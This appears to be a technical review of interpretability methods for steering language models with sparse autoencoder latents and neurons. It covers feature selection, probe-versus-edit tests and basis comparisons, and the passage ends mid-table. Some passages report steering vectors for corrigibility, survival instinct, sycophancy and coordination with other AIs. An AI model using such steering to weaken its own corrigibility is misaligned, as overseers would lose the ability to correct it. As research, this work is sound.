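A latent that fires on every positive sentence and no others has a correlation of 1 with positive sentiment, while one that fires only on the 5 per cent of positive sentences that praise a restaurant has a correlation of 0.16. Both latents might make the output equally positive, but a ranking by correlation would put the second far below the first.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) examined this problem in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. They steered with sets of latents to make text more positive, to make it less toxic, and to make the model answer from a supplied passage instead of from memory. They ranked the latents using four statistical rules, such as difference in mean activation or difference in firing frequency, and included the top k in the steering vector.

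As k grew from 100 to 1,500, success generally rose at first and then levelled off or fell. Another test kept the top 50 latents and added 50 drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the 32 random sets outperformed the top 100, but this is weak evidence because the best of 32 draws would often beat the top 100 by chance.

They also found low-ranked latents whose directions resembled that of a linear probe, and took this as a sign that the latents could steer. Their own results give reason to doubt this, because on the supplied-passage task in Gemma-2-2B, steering along the probe's direction raised success only from 41.1 to 42.4 per cent, while the difference in means reached 60.3 per cent.

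Their remedy, neighbour-integrated selection, changes which latents fill the k places:

1. Take the top 2k latents from an existing ranking as a pool.
2. Start with the highest-ranked latent and add the few latents in the pool whose decoder directions are most similar to its own.
3. Continue down the ranking until there are k latents. With k = 100 and four neighbours each, this gives about 20 core latents and 80 neighbours.
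4. Multiply each neighbour's strength by its cosine similarity to the closest core latent.

Adding neighbours raised the average success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and rule, by a median of about 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain was 4.5 points, from 80.8 to 85.3 per cent, for making Llama-2-7B less toxic. In a separate test on Gemma-2-2B, neighbours did 2.0 to 6.1 points better than random latents from the same pool, so similarity accounts for at least part of the benefit. Using ten times as many latents did worse than the original selection.

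Latents with similar directions don't always represent similar concepts. In the toxicity task, one core latent responded to discussions of values in relationships, while one of its nearest neighbours responded to programming errors. Liu, Wang and Zou note that the method tends not to find meaningful neighbours when the core latent has little to do with the task.

The small gains suggest that missed neighbours were only a minor cause of failure in these tasks. They also say little about whether a few latents would be enough, because each set could contain hundreds. In the extreme case, one could add every latent's decoder direction, weighted by the difference between its mean activation on positive and negative examples. Since the decoder is linear, the sum is

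Σ (mean z_i on positives − mean z_i on negatives) × d_i = mean x̂ on positives − mean x̂ on negatives

This is the ordinary difference in means, computed from the autoencoder's reconstructions. It may steer well, but it no longer depends on finding good individual latents.

### When better selection cannot help

A selection rule can't do better than the best latent in the autoencoder, so the most direct test is to try every latent. Arad and colleagues needed about six seconds per latent to compute an output score on one GPU. At that speed, testing all 16,384 latents of a small Gemma Scope autoencoder would take about 27 hours. To adapt the score, a researcher would replace each latent's token list with words for the target concept. The researcher would then run the full search over steering strengths on the best few dozen latents, using new prompts for the final score.

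If no single latent moves the concept without disturbing other concepts, a better rule for choosing single latents won't help. Small combinations of latents might still work, but there are too many to test them all. Instead, the selection can use information that a real rule wouldn't have. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) does this for image classifiers, using the correct labels to decide which examples count as positive and negative when building a steering direction from SAE activations. The gains were large, and the paper concludes that useful features existed but were hard to select. Such a direction can blend many latents, so a test for featurization error should also limit how many are allowed.

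The failure also has to be specific to the autoencoder's basis, so the difference in means or ReFT-r1 should succeed in steering the same concept at the same layer, with the same strength search and score. As a positive control, the search should also find latents in the same autoencoder that steer other concepts. If both conditions hold and even a favourable search over small sets of latents fails for the original concept, featurization error is the best explanation.

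Published failures rarely meet these conditions. Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different collection of autoencoders, although a similar procedure had worked on Gemma. The model and the autoencoders had both changed, so either could be responsible. Liu, Wang and Zou tested four rules on the supplied-passage task in Gemma-2-2B. With neighbours added, the rules scored 59.5 to 60.1 per cent, compared with 60.3 per cent for the ordinary difference in means. The gap is smaller than the variation between runs. A larger gap, shared by all four rules, might have indicated a limit of the basis, because the difference in means uses no autoencoder.

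## Separating probe quality from neuron choice

Before researchers steered with autoencoder latents, many looked for concepts in individual neurons. Antverg and Belinkov separated probe quality from neuron choice by pairing each ranking of neurons with more than one classifier.

### Grading a ranking with its own probe

Researchers used to train a probe to predict an attribute, such as tense, from all the neurons in a word's activation, and rank the neurons with it. They then used the same kind of probe to predict the attribute from only the top k neurons, and took its accuracy as a measure of the ranking's quality.

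Here is an invented example of how this can go wrong. Each entry is the accuracy of a probe that reads 50 neurons:

| | Method A's ranking | Method B's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Method A's probe | 90% | 93% |
| Method B's probe | 77% | 80% |

Method B ranks neurons better with either probe, and method A's only advantage is a stronger classifier. The older practice produces only the 90 and the 80, which makes method A seem to rank neurons better.

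### Three rankings and two classifiers

No one can test every ranking of 768 neurons, so Antverg and Belinkov compared three ways of producing one:

- **Linear weights.** Train a linear classifier and rank the neurons by the absolute size of their weights, averaged over the labels.
- **Gaussian selection.** Fit a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the activations for each label, and classify a word by the distribution that suits it best. Choose the neuron that classifies best alone, then the one that helps most when added to it, and so on.
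- **Difference of class means.** Rank each neuron by how much its average value differs between labels, without training a classifier. They called this ranking Probeless.

A Gaussian fitted to all the neurons also gives the distribution for any subset, so the Gaussian search needs only one round of training. The same search with linear classifiers would require training almost 300,000 of them.

If q_i(z) is the average value of neuron i over words with label z, its Probeless score is

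r_i = Σ |q_i(z) − q_i(z′)|

summed over pairs of labels. A neuron that averages 0.2 on present-tense verbs and 0.9 on past-tense verbs scores 0.7 for that pair. With two labels, Probeless ranks neurons by the pattern, while linear weights rank them by the filter.

The experiment also included each ranking in reverse and a random ranking, for seven in all. For each ranking, the researchers trained a linear and a Gaussian classifier on the top k neurons, for k up to 150. They repeated this for 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in multilingual BERT, covering nine languages, 13 attributes and layers 2, 7 and 12.

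The reversed and random rankings served as controls. With either classifier, each ranking generally did better than random neurons, which did better than the same ranking reversed. So all three rankings found informative neurons.

### When random neurons beat the best ones

In almost half of the combinations, every proper ranking beat the random ranking, which in turn beat every reversed ranking, even across classifiers. The other combinations followed two stranger patterns.

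In one pattern, the Gaussian classifier did better with neurons in random or even reversed rank order than the linear classifier did with its own top neurons, once the sets were large enough. In the other, the linear classifier did better with neurons in random or reversed order than the Gaussian classifier did with its own top neurons. The Gaussian classifier's accuracy sometimes fell as it received more neurons, and could drop below that of always guessing the most common label. In both patterns, someone following the older practice would have attributed the difference to the ranking, although it came from the classifier.

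Control-task selectivity (accuracy on real labels minus accuracy on random ones) helped explain the Gaussian classifier's success. Beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian classifier was less selective than the linear one in every combination, which suggests that it was memorising which words had which labels. Most part-of-speech combinations followed this pattern. Pronouns and determiners form small, fixed sets of words, so a classifier that memorises them gets many answers right. The Gaussian classifier failed in some combinations because few or none of their informative neurons had bell-shaped distributions.

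Comparing the rankings themselves requires keeping the classifier fixed. The linear classifier was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small sets of neurons, but less accurate for large sets. One likely reason is that the Gaussian search tests every neuron individually but only a tiny share of the possible larger sets. It also tends to miss informative neurons whose values don't follow a bell curve. The Probeless ranking usually did worse than both.

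### Encoded and used information

An activation encodes tense if a classifier can predict tense from it. The model uses that information if changing it changes the tense of the output. To test whether the model uses the information, Antverg and Belinkov edited the top k neurons of each ranking, ran the remaining layers and checked which word the model predicted. They did this in English, Spanish and French. The sentences contained no blanks, so without edits the model would normally reproduce each word.

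Their metric was the share of predictions with the correct lemma (dictionary form) but a different value of the attribute. If the target is tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts as a success. Changing it to "make" doesn't count because the tense is the same, and "prepared" doesn't count because the verb is different. The metric doesn't fully test selectivity, since changing the Spanish "rojo" to "rojas" would count as a success for gender even though the number changed too.

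They first tried setting neurons to zero. In most combinations, they could zero about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, without affecting the output. With 600 to 700 zeroed, the model mostly predicted meaningless punctuation. The rankings showed no clear differences, and some worked better in reverse. This experiment alone would have made the choice of neurons seem not to matter.

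The other edit moved each selected neuron towards its average for the new label:

x′_i = x_i + α_i (q_i(new) − q_i(old))

The multiplier α_i fell from 8 for the highest-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest-ranked in the set. For Spanish gender at layer 2, moving the 50 neurons ranked highest by Probeless in this way changed 49 per cent of the words, and 37 per cent of all predictions were successes. Setting the same number of neurons to zero changed 1 per cent of the words and produced no successes.

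The next table averages the published results over 24 combinations of language, attribute and layer. It gives the success rate at the point where adding neurons stopped helping much, followed by the number of neurons edited.

| Model | Probeless | Linear weights | Gaussian selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 25%, 59 neurons | 21%, 93 neurons | 16%, 91 neurons |
| XLM-R (another multilingual model) | 20%, 51 neurons | 20%, 79 neurons | 9%, 90 neurons |
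| Three single-language models | 36%, 33 neurons | 36%, 51 neurons | 32%, 53 neurons |

In multilingual BERT, Probeless had the highest success rate in 19 of the 24 combinations, and linear weights had the highest in the other five. In the other models, Probeless needed fewer neurons, but its average success rate was no higher. The Gaussian ranking did worst in all three rows, although its small sets of neurons had been the best for probing. Antverg and Belinkov concluded that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not the same, and that Probeless tends to select neurons the model uses.

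The comparison favours Probeless, however, because the edit moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its class means. If that difference is 0.7 for one neuron and 0.1 for another, a multiplier of 8 moves them by 5.6 and 0.8. Probeless ranks the neurons with the largest differences first, so with two labels it produces the longest possible edit for any k. Stronger edits raised the success rate but also caused more unrelated errors, and Probeless likewise had a higher success rate and more unrelated errors than the other rankings. Some of its advantage may therefore come from stronger edits instead of better neurons. Comparing the rankings with edits of equal length would show how much.

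Another way to compare rankings is to check how much they agree. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023), the neurons chosen by Probeless usually matched other methods' choices more closely than those chosen by linear weights did. But agreement is weaker evidence than an edit, because several rankings can place the same neurons near the top even if the model doesn't use them.

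Autoencoder latents can also encode information that the model doesn't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks down a true-or-false probe into latents and ablates them. Ablating latents chosen by both their activity and their alignment with the probe changed the model's behaviour in 17.6 per cent of cases, nearly three times as often as ablating those chosen by alignment alone.

### Detecting with a few neurons, steering with thousands

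*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) uses one set of neurons to detect tool-use errors and a much larger set to steer away from them. It covers six models that can call external tools such as search engines. The models made three kinds of error: calling a tool when no suitable one was available, failing to call one the task required, and giving the right tool the wrong arguments.

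The neurons here are units inside the feed-forward network. Each neuron has a fixed vector, which it multiplies by its current value and adds to the residual stream. The length of the resulting vector is the neuron's contribution. The method has four steps:

1. Rank all neurons by average contribution, once on runs with the error and once on correct runs. Combine the top 3 per cent of both lists. For unnecessary calls in Qwen3-4B, this gave 13,440 of 350,208 neurons.
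2. Train a sparse probe on those neurons to detect the error. In the same example, the probe kept 51 of them.
3. At each layer, add up the vectors that all the selected neurons write, and subtract the average for failed runs from the average for correct runs. Scale the result to a standard length to get the steering direction.
4. Steer only when the probe predicts an error.

A sparse probe selecting from all the neurons needed one or two to detect missing calls, 2 to 16 to detect unnecessary ones, and about 128 to detect wrong arguments.

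These detectors were accurate, with an AUROC between 0.90 and 1.00 for missing and unnecessary calls. But detectors using the same number of random neurons from the same layers had AUROCs within 0.011 of those using the selected neurons. Detection was so easy that its accuracy gave almost no information about which neurons to steer. Steering the neurons with the largest probe weights was also not clearly better than the controls (p = 0.24).

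The directions built from the larger set did work. Without steering, Qwen3-4B called a nonexistent tool in 53.4 per cent of cases. Steering in one direction reduced this to zero, and steering in the other raised it to 88.6 per cent. At the strength used in the main experiment, steering every prompt reduced unnecessary calls of all kinds in that model from 27.1 to 0.6 per cent, but it also reduced required calls from 75.6 to 51.1 per cent. When the detector decided when to steer, the rate of unnecessary calls was 3.4 per cent and the rate of required calls was 91.1 per cent.

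These are the averages for the six models:

| Condition | Unnecessary calls | Required calls made |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 13.1% | 68.9% |
| Detector and chosen directions | 2.6% | 83.1% |
| Chosen directions on shuffled prompts | 13.8% | 69.0% |
| Detector and random directions | 8.0% | 69.5% |

The full method needed both the detector and the directions. About half of the average gain in required calls came from one model, Gemma-3-4B, whose rate rose from 7.8 to 50.8 per cent.

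Random directions sometimes had a large effect. In Qwen3-4B, combining one with the detector reduced unnecessary calls from 27.1 to 5.6 per cent, which is most of the full method's effect. The table uses only one random draw per model, and draws can differ greatly. A separate test on Qwen3-4B steered every prompt with five directions built from randomly chosen neurons in the same layers. Unnecessary calls averaged 16.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 12.2 points, compared with 0.6 per cent for the chosen direction. All the directions had the same length, so edit length doesn't explain the gap.

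In Qwen3-4B, neurons' contributions on failed and correct runs had a correlation of 0.946, so the ranking mostly finds neurons with large contributions whether or not the run fails. It would therefore still be wrong to call the 13,440 neurons "tool-error neurons". The information about errors comes mainly from subtracting the two averages in step 3. Ke and colleagues claim control for the directions, not for each neuron in them.

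For wrong arguments, detection worked fairly well (AUROC 0.86 to 0.90), but steering had no effect either way. The activations therefore encoded the error, but these directions didn't control it.

### Concepts spread over many neurons

Suppose 100 neurons each carry a slightly noisy copy of sentiment, and the model uses their average. A probe can read sentiment from any one of them, but setting that neuron to zero removes only 1 per cent of the signal. A sparse probe needs only a few of the 100, and chance largely determines which ones it keeps.

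Something like this may explain the mixed evidence on "hallucination neurons", a small group of neurons that predict when a model will make things up. In *H-Neurons* (2025), amplifying such neurons generally made models more willing to accept false premises and follow harmful instructions. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B with three sets of questions. Of the 22 neurons selected, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the probe had left out. A probe that spreads its weight over correlated neurons ranked them very differently, with at most a quarter of the selected neurons near the top.

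The selected neurons can differ between probes fitted to the same data. When Ke and colleagues changed only the random seed used to fit their probes to all the neurons in Qwen3-4B, 12 per cent of the top 100 neurons for unnecessary calls stayed the same, as did 36 per cent for missing calls and 61 per cent for wrong arguments.

Edits to hallucination neurons have had small effects on factual accuracy. Cavus and colleagues found that setting nine of them to zero lowered the share of trivia questions answered correctly from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2 per cent. The difference between the two edits is only one point, and it is in an unexpected direction, since removing neurons that cause hallucination should make answers more accurate.

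Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found that editing hallucination neurons had no significant effect in three models. Setting the neurons to zero changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their values changed it by 0.06. They suggest that the cause of hallucination is spread over many neurons that can substitute for one another. But the result would look the same if the models didn't use these neurons. Editing a whole cluster of correlated neurons would be a better test, though even if that changed the hallucination rate, it wouldn't identify which neurons in the cluster mattered.

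Choosing a larger set is difficult because neurons interact. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) edited 64 neurons, which were entries of the attention heads' outputs, to make three models do tasks such as translating a word without being given any examples. Average accuracy was 8 per cent without an edit, 67 per cent when they ranked neurons individually by predicted effect, and 92 per cent when they repeatedly revised the whole set. The revision also gave each neuron its own strength, so choosing better neurons may account for only part of the gain. Still, someone who tried only the simpler ranking would underestimate what editing 64 neurons can do.

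As with latents, enlarging the set of neurons eventually gives ordinary difference-in-means steering, because that is the same as moving all 768 neurons by the difference in class means.

Results for one kind of neuron may not hold for another, because a concept that seems spread over many neurons at one point in the model may be concentrated in a few at another. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest sets of units that could account for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The sets were about 100 times smaller when they consisted of units inside the feed-forward network rather than entries of its output. The paper also reports a single internal unit in a related model that could change the top answer from a state's capital to the state itself in most of 50 questions.

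If no small set of neurons works, the search may have missed a good set, or the concept may lie along a direction that combines many neurons.

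## Testing and replacing the feature basis

If several selection rules have failed on the same autoencoder, the next thing to test is the basis. The autoencoder may not reconstruct the concept, which leaves the concept in the SAE error term. It may split the concept over so many latents that no small set of them moves it. Or its latents may mix the concept with another one, so that steering towards one also moves the other. Rebuilding a working steering vector from latents can help detect these faults, as can repeating the failed experiment in a different basis.

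### Variance the autoencoder leaves out

The usual measure of what an autoencoder misses is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). It divides the squared reconstruction error by the spread of the activations around their mean:

FVU = average ‖x − x̂‖² / average ‖x − mean x‖²

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0 for perfect reconstruction and 1 for an autoencoder that always returns the mean activation. In the main autoencoders that Guo and colleagues used, the FVU ranged from 0.045 for Gemma-2-9B to 0.275 for Llama-3.1-8B.

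An autoencoder with a low FVU can still miss a concept. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 100, and sentiment shifts them along one direction by +1 for positive sentences and −1 for negative ones. If both kinds are equally common, sentiment contributes a variance of 1. An FVU of 0.045 leaves a variance of 4.5 unexplained, so the autoencoder could miss sentiment completely, along with three other concepts of the same size. An autoencoder that reconstructs sentiment perfectly could also have an FVU of 0.045.

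A check on the concept itself is more useful. Every activation is the sum of its reconstruction and its error, so the difference in means splits exactly into two parts:

Δx = Δx̂ + Δe

Here Δ is the average over positive sentences minus the average over negative ones. A researcher can steer with Δx̂ and Δe separately. If Δe makes the output more positive and Δx̂ doesn't, the latents' activations are missing the part of the concept that the model uses.

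### Linear mixing

Suppose a model represents concepts A and B along two directions, a and b, which have length 1 and are at right angles. An autoencoder has learned a latent with the decoder direction 0.8a + 0.6b. Steering with it at a strength of 5 adds

5 × (0.8a + 0.6b) = 4a + 3b

so A moves by 4 and B by 3. Changing the strength doesn't help, because B always moves three-quarters as far as A. A researcher who scored only A would see a strong effect and no problem.

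The FVU doesn't reveal the mixing either. If another latent has the direction −0.6a + 0.8b, weighted sums of the two can reproduce any combination of A and B exactly. One such sum even cancels the unwanted concept:

4 × (0.8a + 0.6b) − 3 × (−0.6a + 0.8b) = 5a

A researcher with labels for both concepts could find this combination. It needs only two latents, so failing to find it would count as probe error. If cancelling the unwanted concepts takes many latents, the error is in the basis.

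Without labels, perfect reconstruction doesn't determine which combination to use. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, study this problem for autoencoders trained on the differences between pairs of activations. They assume that the model represents concepts linearly. They prove that an autoencoder with no sparsity constraint can recover the concepts' directions only up to an invertible matrix L:

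learned directions = true directions × L

The pair (0.8, 0.6) could be one column of L. Every invertible L gives the same reconstructions, so the data can't rule any of them out. Joshi and colleagues also show that recovering concepts up to such a mixture isn't enough to find steering vectors for single concepts without more labelled examples.

Their remedy is to make the autoencoder describe each difference with as few latents as possible. A difference in A alone takes one latent to describe in an unmixed basis but two in the mixed basis above, with coefficients of 0.8 and −0.6, so sparsity favours the unmixed basis. But if A and B always changed together by equal amounts, a single latent for a + b would be the sparsest description, and favouring sparsity would produce a mixture. The proof therefore requires, among other things, that for any two concepts, some pairs of texts change the first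 without the second and some change the second without the first.

Ordinary sparse autoencoders also favour sparsity, but they learn from single activations and have no such guarantee. Joshi and colleagues compared the methods on Gemma-2-2B, using a dataset with two correlated concepts. The average correlation between the learned units and the concepts was 0.90 for their method, 0.58 for Gemma Scope, and 0.50 to 0.55 for three ordinary types of autoencoder trained from scratch. The gap was much smaller when only the language of the text varied (0.91 for their method and 0.86 for Gemma Scope), and it almost disappeared on a set of refusal prompts.

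There is less evidence on steering. Most of their tests compared a steering vector with the actual difference between two activations, without generating text. In one test that did generate text, they used the unit from each basis that correlated best with gender labels, so only the basis changed. Their unit switched the text to female pronouns at a lower strength than the Gemma Scope latent did, but counting pronouns doesn't show whether other concepts changed too. They also found that widening their autoencoder made its steering vectors more accurate even though its units matched the concepts much less closely, so a closer match doesn't always mean better steering.

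### Rebuilding a vector that works

A pass-through test starts from a steering vector that already works, such as a difference in means. The researcher encodes the vector with the autoencoder, decodes the result, and steers with the rebuilt vector. The dictionary can express the concept if the rebuilt vector works as well as the original; otherwise, the dictionary seems to be missing something.

Steering vectors rebuilt from sparse autoencoder latents often fail. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, cite two earlier investigations. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that rebuilt vectors did much worse at tasks such as translating English into Spanish, and blamed reconstruction error. Conmy and colleagues decomposed steering vectors for GPT-2-XL and found that some latents had no obvious connection with the target behaviour.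 Removing these latents sometimes improved steering.

To find out why, Mayne and colleagues examined a vector for corrigibility in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They built it from 340 pairs of prompts by subtracting the average activation for uncorrigible or neutral answers from the average for corrigible ones. When they encoded the vector with a Gemma Scope autoencoder, they found two problems that can occur even with a good dictionary.

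One problem is that a steering vector doesn't look like the activations the autoencoder learned from. It is much shorter, so the encoder's bias (the constant b_enc) largely determines which latents fire. Mayne and colleagues showed this by encoding a vector of zeros, which contains no concept at all:

| Latent | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
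| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

These four latents were among the five most active for both vectors. The corrigibility vector itself accounts for only about 6 of the 95 units of activity in latent 4888.

Making the vector longer doesn't solve this. Natural activations have a large negative component along latent 4888's direction whatever the text is about, and the encoder has a bias of 86.20 that cancels it. Subtracting one average activation from another removes that shared component, so nothing offsets the bias. Making the corrigibility vector ten times as long would raise the latent's activity to about 149, whereas on ordinary text it averages close to zero.

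The other problem is that an encoder can't return negative values. A difference between two sets of prompts should include latents that become less active as well as those that become more active. Of the latents that fired on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2 per cent were more active on the negative prompts. Encoding the steering vector gives such latents a value of 0, as if they were irrelevant.

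When the encoder omits a negative value for one latent, it can also output a spurious positive value for another. Latent 14004 fired strongly on the negative prompts and not on the positive ones, so the vector should reduce it. Its direction has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of latent 3517, which rarely fired on either set. Moving by −5 along the first direction therefore also moves +4.1 along the second, so the encoder assigned latent 3517 a positive activation.

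A failed pass-through test may only show that the encoder doesn't work on steering vectors. As a fairer test, Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the positive and negative prompts separately and then subtracting their feature activations, though they had not yet tried this. The encoder then receives only natural activations, and the differences can be negative. Decoding these differences gives Δx̂, the part of the difference in means that the autoencoder reconstructs. If steering with Δx̂ fails but steering with the full difference in means works, the missing effect depends on Δe, the part in the error term.

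The number of latents matters too. Guo and colleagues report that the decoders of all four of their main autoencoders have full rank, which means that some weighted sum of latents equals any vector one could choose. For Gemma-2-2B, 2,304 suitable latents would be enough to rebuild even a random direction. A rebuild with freely chosen weights and no limit on the number of latents would therefore always succeed and prove nothing. It is more informative to start with the few latents whose average activity differs most between positive and negative prompts, and add more until the rebuilt vector works:

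| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A few latents steer as well as the original vector | The basis is adequate, and the earlier failure came from selection |
| Only hundreds or thousands of latents do | The basis splits or mixes the concept, or the ranking of latents is poor |
| All the latents together fail, and Δe alone works | The concept is mainly in the error term |
| Both parts fail alone, and their sum works | The effect needs both parts, or each part is too weak alone |

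Each vector needs its own strength sweep, since a rebuilt vector may be shorter than the original.

### Filtering a vector through an autoencoder

In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) passed activations through an autoencoder before computing steering vectors, and reported that this generally improved steering. This result seems to conflict with the failures of rebuilt vectors.

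They ranked latents by how much their average activation differed between positive and negative examples, kept the top k, and set the others to zero. They then decoded each example, added back its error term, and computed the difference in means from the results. The filtered vector is

Σ (over the top k latents) Δz_i d_i + Δe

where Δz_i is the difference in latent i's average activation and d_i is its decoder direction. Keeping every latent would give back the original vector exactly, so the filter works purely by removing the contributions of low-ranked latents. It also avoids both of the problems that Mayne and colleagues found, because the encoder reads only natural activations and the differences can be negative.

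Zhao and colleagues tested six concepts with 50 prompts each. Their success rate is the number of outputs in the desired direction with steering, minus the number without it, divided by 50. These are the results for difference in means in Llama-3.1-8B, whose autoencoder had 131,072 latents:

| Concept | Unfiltered | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 38% | 46% | 40% | 36% | 40% |
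| Refusal | 34% | 32% | 30% | 26% | 28% |
| Sycophancy | 16% | 22% | 26% | 20% | 22% |
| Survival instinct | 14% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 22% |
| Myopic reward | 2% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| Corrigibility | 14% | 18% | 10% | 10% | 16% |

Zhao and colleagues compared the unfiltered vector with the best of the four filtered ones, and found that filtering raised the average success rate from 19.7 to 25.7 per cent. But the best of four noisy results will usually look better than a single one, even if filtering has no effect. Averaged over all four values of k, the success rate with filtering was 21.8 per cent, a gain of about two points. For steering vectors taken from linear probes, the average fell from 17.3 to 14.1 per cent.

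They also put the discarded latents back and amplified them by increasing amounts, which generally made steering worse. This shows that those latents can do harm when amplified, but not how much harm they do at their normal size.

The error term stays in the filtered vector, so the experiment is not a pure pass-through test. If a concept were entirely in Δe, the filtered vector would still steer towards it. The results show that a difference in means often works about as well after most of the dictionary's latents are removed. They can't show that a small set is enough, because at least 1,000 latents remained.

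### One selection method in three bases

A researcher can also replace the basis instead of repairing it, while keeping the same selection method. Mueller and colleagues did this in *MIB*, the benchmark that includes the "carry the one" task. Their experiments swap values between prompts instead of pushing the activation in a fixed direction. For example, the model might run on "17+25=" with some of its units set to the values they had on "30+47=". Only the first sum requires carrying a one, so if the swapped units represent only the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

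They trained a mask to choose which units to swap, using pairs of prompts with known correct outcomes. They applied the same method to the activation's own entries (neurons), its principal components, and the latents of public autoencoders. Principal components are directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the activations vary along them.

Mueller and colleagues also ran distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns its own directions for each concept from the same kind of supervision. They call its score a "skyline", a level for judging the unsupervised bases.

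The tasks include two sets of multiple-choice questions, one about the colours of objects and one about school science. In both sets, the concepts are the correct answer and its position in the list. RAVEL is a set of prompts about the country, continent and language of cities. Half of its swaps should change the answer and half should leave it unchanged, so a method that always changes the answer scores badly.

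The next table averages the published scores over the concepts in each task and over Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The published scores are already averages over layers.

| Task | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object colours | 85.8 | 74.8 | 56.8 | 65.5 | 57.0 |
| School science | 81.5 | 74.8 | 74.5 | 63.3 | 55.3 |
| RAVEL | 65.0 | 58.7 | 53.8 | 55.8 | 48.2 |
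| Carrying in addition | 42.5 | 40.0 | 34.5 | 35.0 | 32.0 |

SAE latents scored lower than neurons on all four tasks. Because the selection method was the same for both, this is better evidence about the basis than a comparison in which the method and the basis both change. The result is also consistent with the low SAE scores on AxBench. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are no better than neurons as units for these concepts.

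But the same method may not work equally well in every basis. An autoencoder has several times as many latents as the activation has entries, so the mask has more choices to learn from the same examples. The colour task has 110 training examples, the science task 2,251, the addition task 34,400 and RAVEL 100,000. The latents were 9.3 and 11.5 points behind neurons on the two smaller tasks, but only 5.0 and 2.8 behind on the two larger ones. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this pattern is only a hint that selection explains part of the gap. Training the masks on increasing numbers of RAVEL examples would test this explanation directly.

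Mueller and colleagues also say they didn't search exhaustively for the best settings of any method. Because swaps use naturally occurring values, a basis that does badly here might still steer well with a larger push, or vice versa.

### What the skyline can show

On the colour task, DAS outperforms the autoencoder by about 20 points, but this gap doesn't isolate the effect of a bad basis because DAS changes both the basis and how features are selected. It starts from random directions and adjusts them until swapping the activation's components along them produces the predicted answers. This builds units for the concept in question, so there is no separate selection step. The lead could come from better directions, better use of the labels, or both.

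DAS outperformed neurons, and Mueller and colleagues take this as evidence that directions combining several neurons are generally better units than single neurons. But principal components also combine neurons, and they scored lower than single neurons on every task. Freedom to point in any direction is evidently not enough, and the labels that shape the directions must matter too.

Two further experiments would separate the explanations. The first is to rotate the neuron basis at random and train the same mask on the rotated units, which shows how much the original axes matter. The second is to use latents to rebuild a direction that DAS has found. If five latents are enough, the dictionary contained the concept and training the mask failed to select it, but if it takes thousands, the basis is more likely the problem.

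The skyline is still useful as a positive control. In Llama-3.1-8B, DAS controlled the position of the correct answer in the colour task with 91 per cent accuracy at its best layer, compared with 65 per cent for SAE latents at theirs. The model therefore represents that position in a form that an edit can change, and the latents' lower score isn't due to the concept being missing from the model. No method did better than chance on addition in Gemma-2, so the comparison there gives no evidence about the bases. Neurons scored slightly higher than DAS on that task, and also on the answer itself in Gemma-2's colour task (99 against 97 per cent, each at its best layer), so DAS is not a strict upper limit.

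A later competition raised the skyline. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report two extensions of DAS, both from the only team that entered this part of the competition. One adds a small neural network during training, and the other adds only a simple nonlinear function. On RAVEL in Llama-3.1-8B, the scores rose as follows:

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
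|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| With a simple nonlinear function | 84 | 70 | 72 |
| With a small neural network | 83 | 70 | 72 |

The gains on the colour task were smaller, usually 1 to 4 points. On the addition task, the simpler extension scored 53 and DAS scored 54.

A higher skyline may not be a fairer one, because a flexible featurizer might learn the concept itself instead of finding it in the model, as Arad and colleagues warn in their shared-task report. Control tasks address the same problem for probes, and a similar control could work here, with the featurizer trained to produce answers that follow a random rule. The simpler extension did about as well as the more flexible one, which suggests that extra flexibility wasn't the main source of the gain, but either extension could still have learned the concept itself.

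### A second dictionary for the same model

Replacing one autoencoder with another changes less than replacing it with neurons, because the new units are still sparse latents. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues swapped autoencoders to check their main result, that probe coefficients greatly overstated the first-order effect of steering with a latent. If the original autoencoder caused the overstatement, a different one might remove it.

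The rule for choosing the second autoencoder was set before the results were examined. The second autoencoder had to read activations from the same place in the model, have a different number of latents, and match the first as closely as possible in the average number of latents active at once. Its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) could be at most 0.5 and at most twice that of the first. Without these limits, a gap might persist only because the second autoencoder reconstructed the activations poorly.

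| Model | FVU of first autoencoder | FVU of second | Limit | Eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
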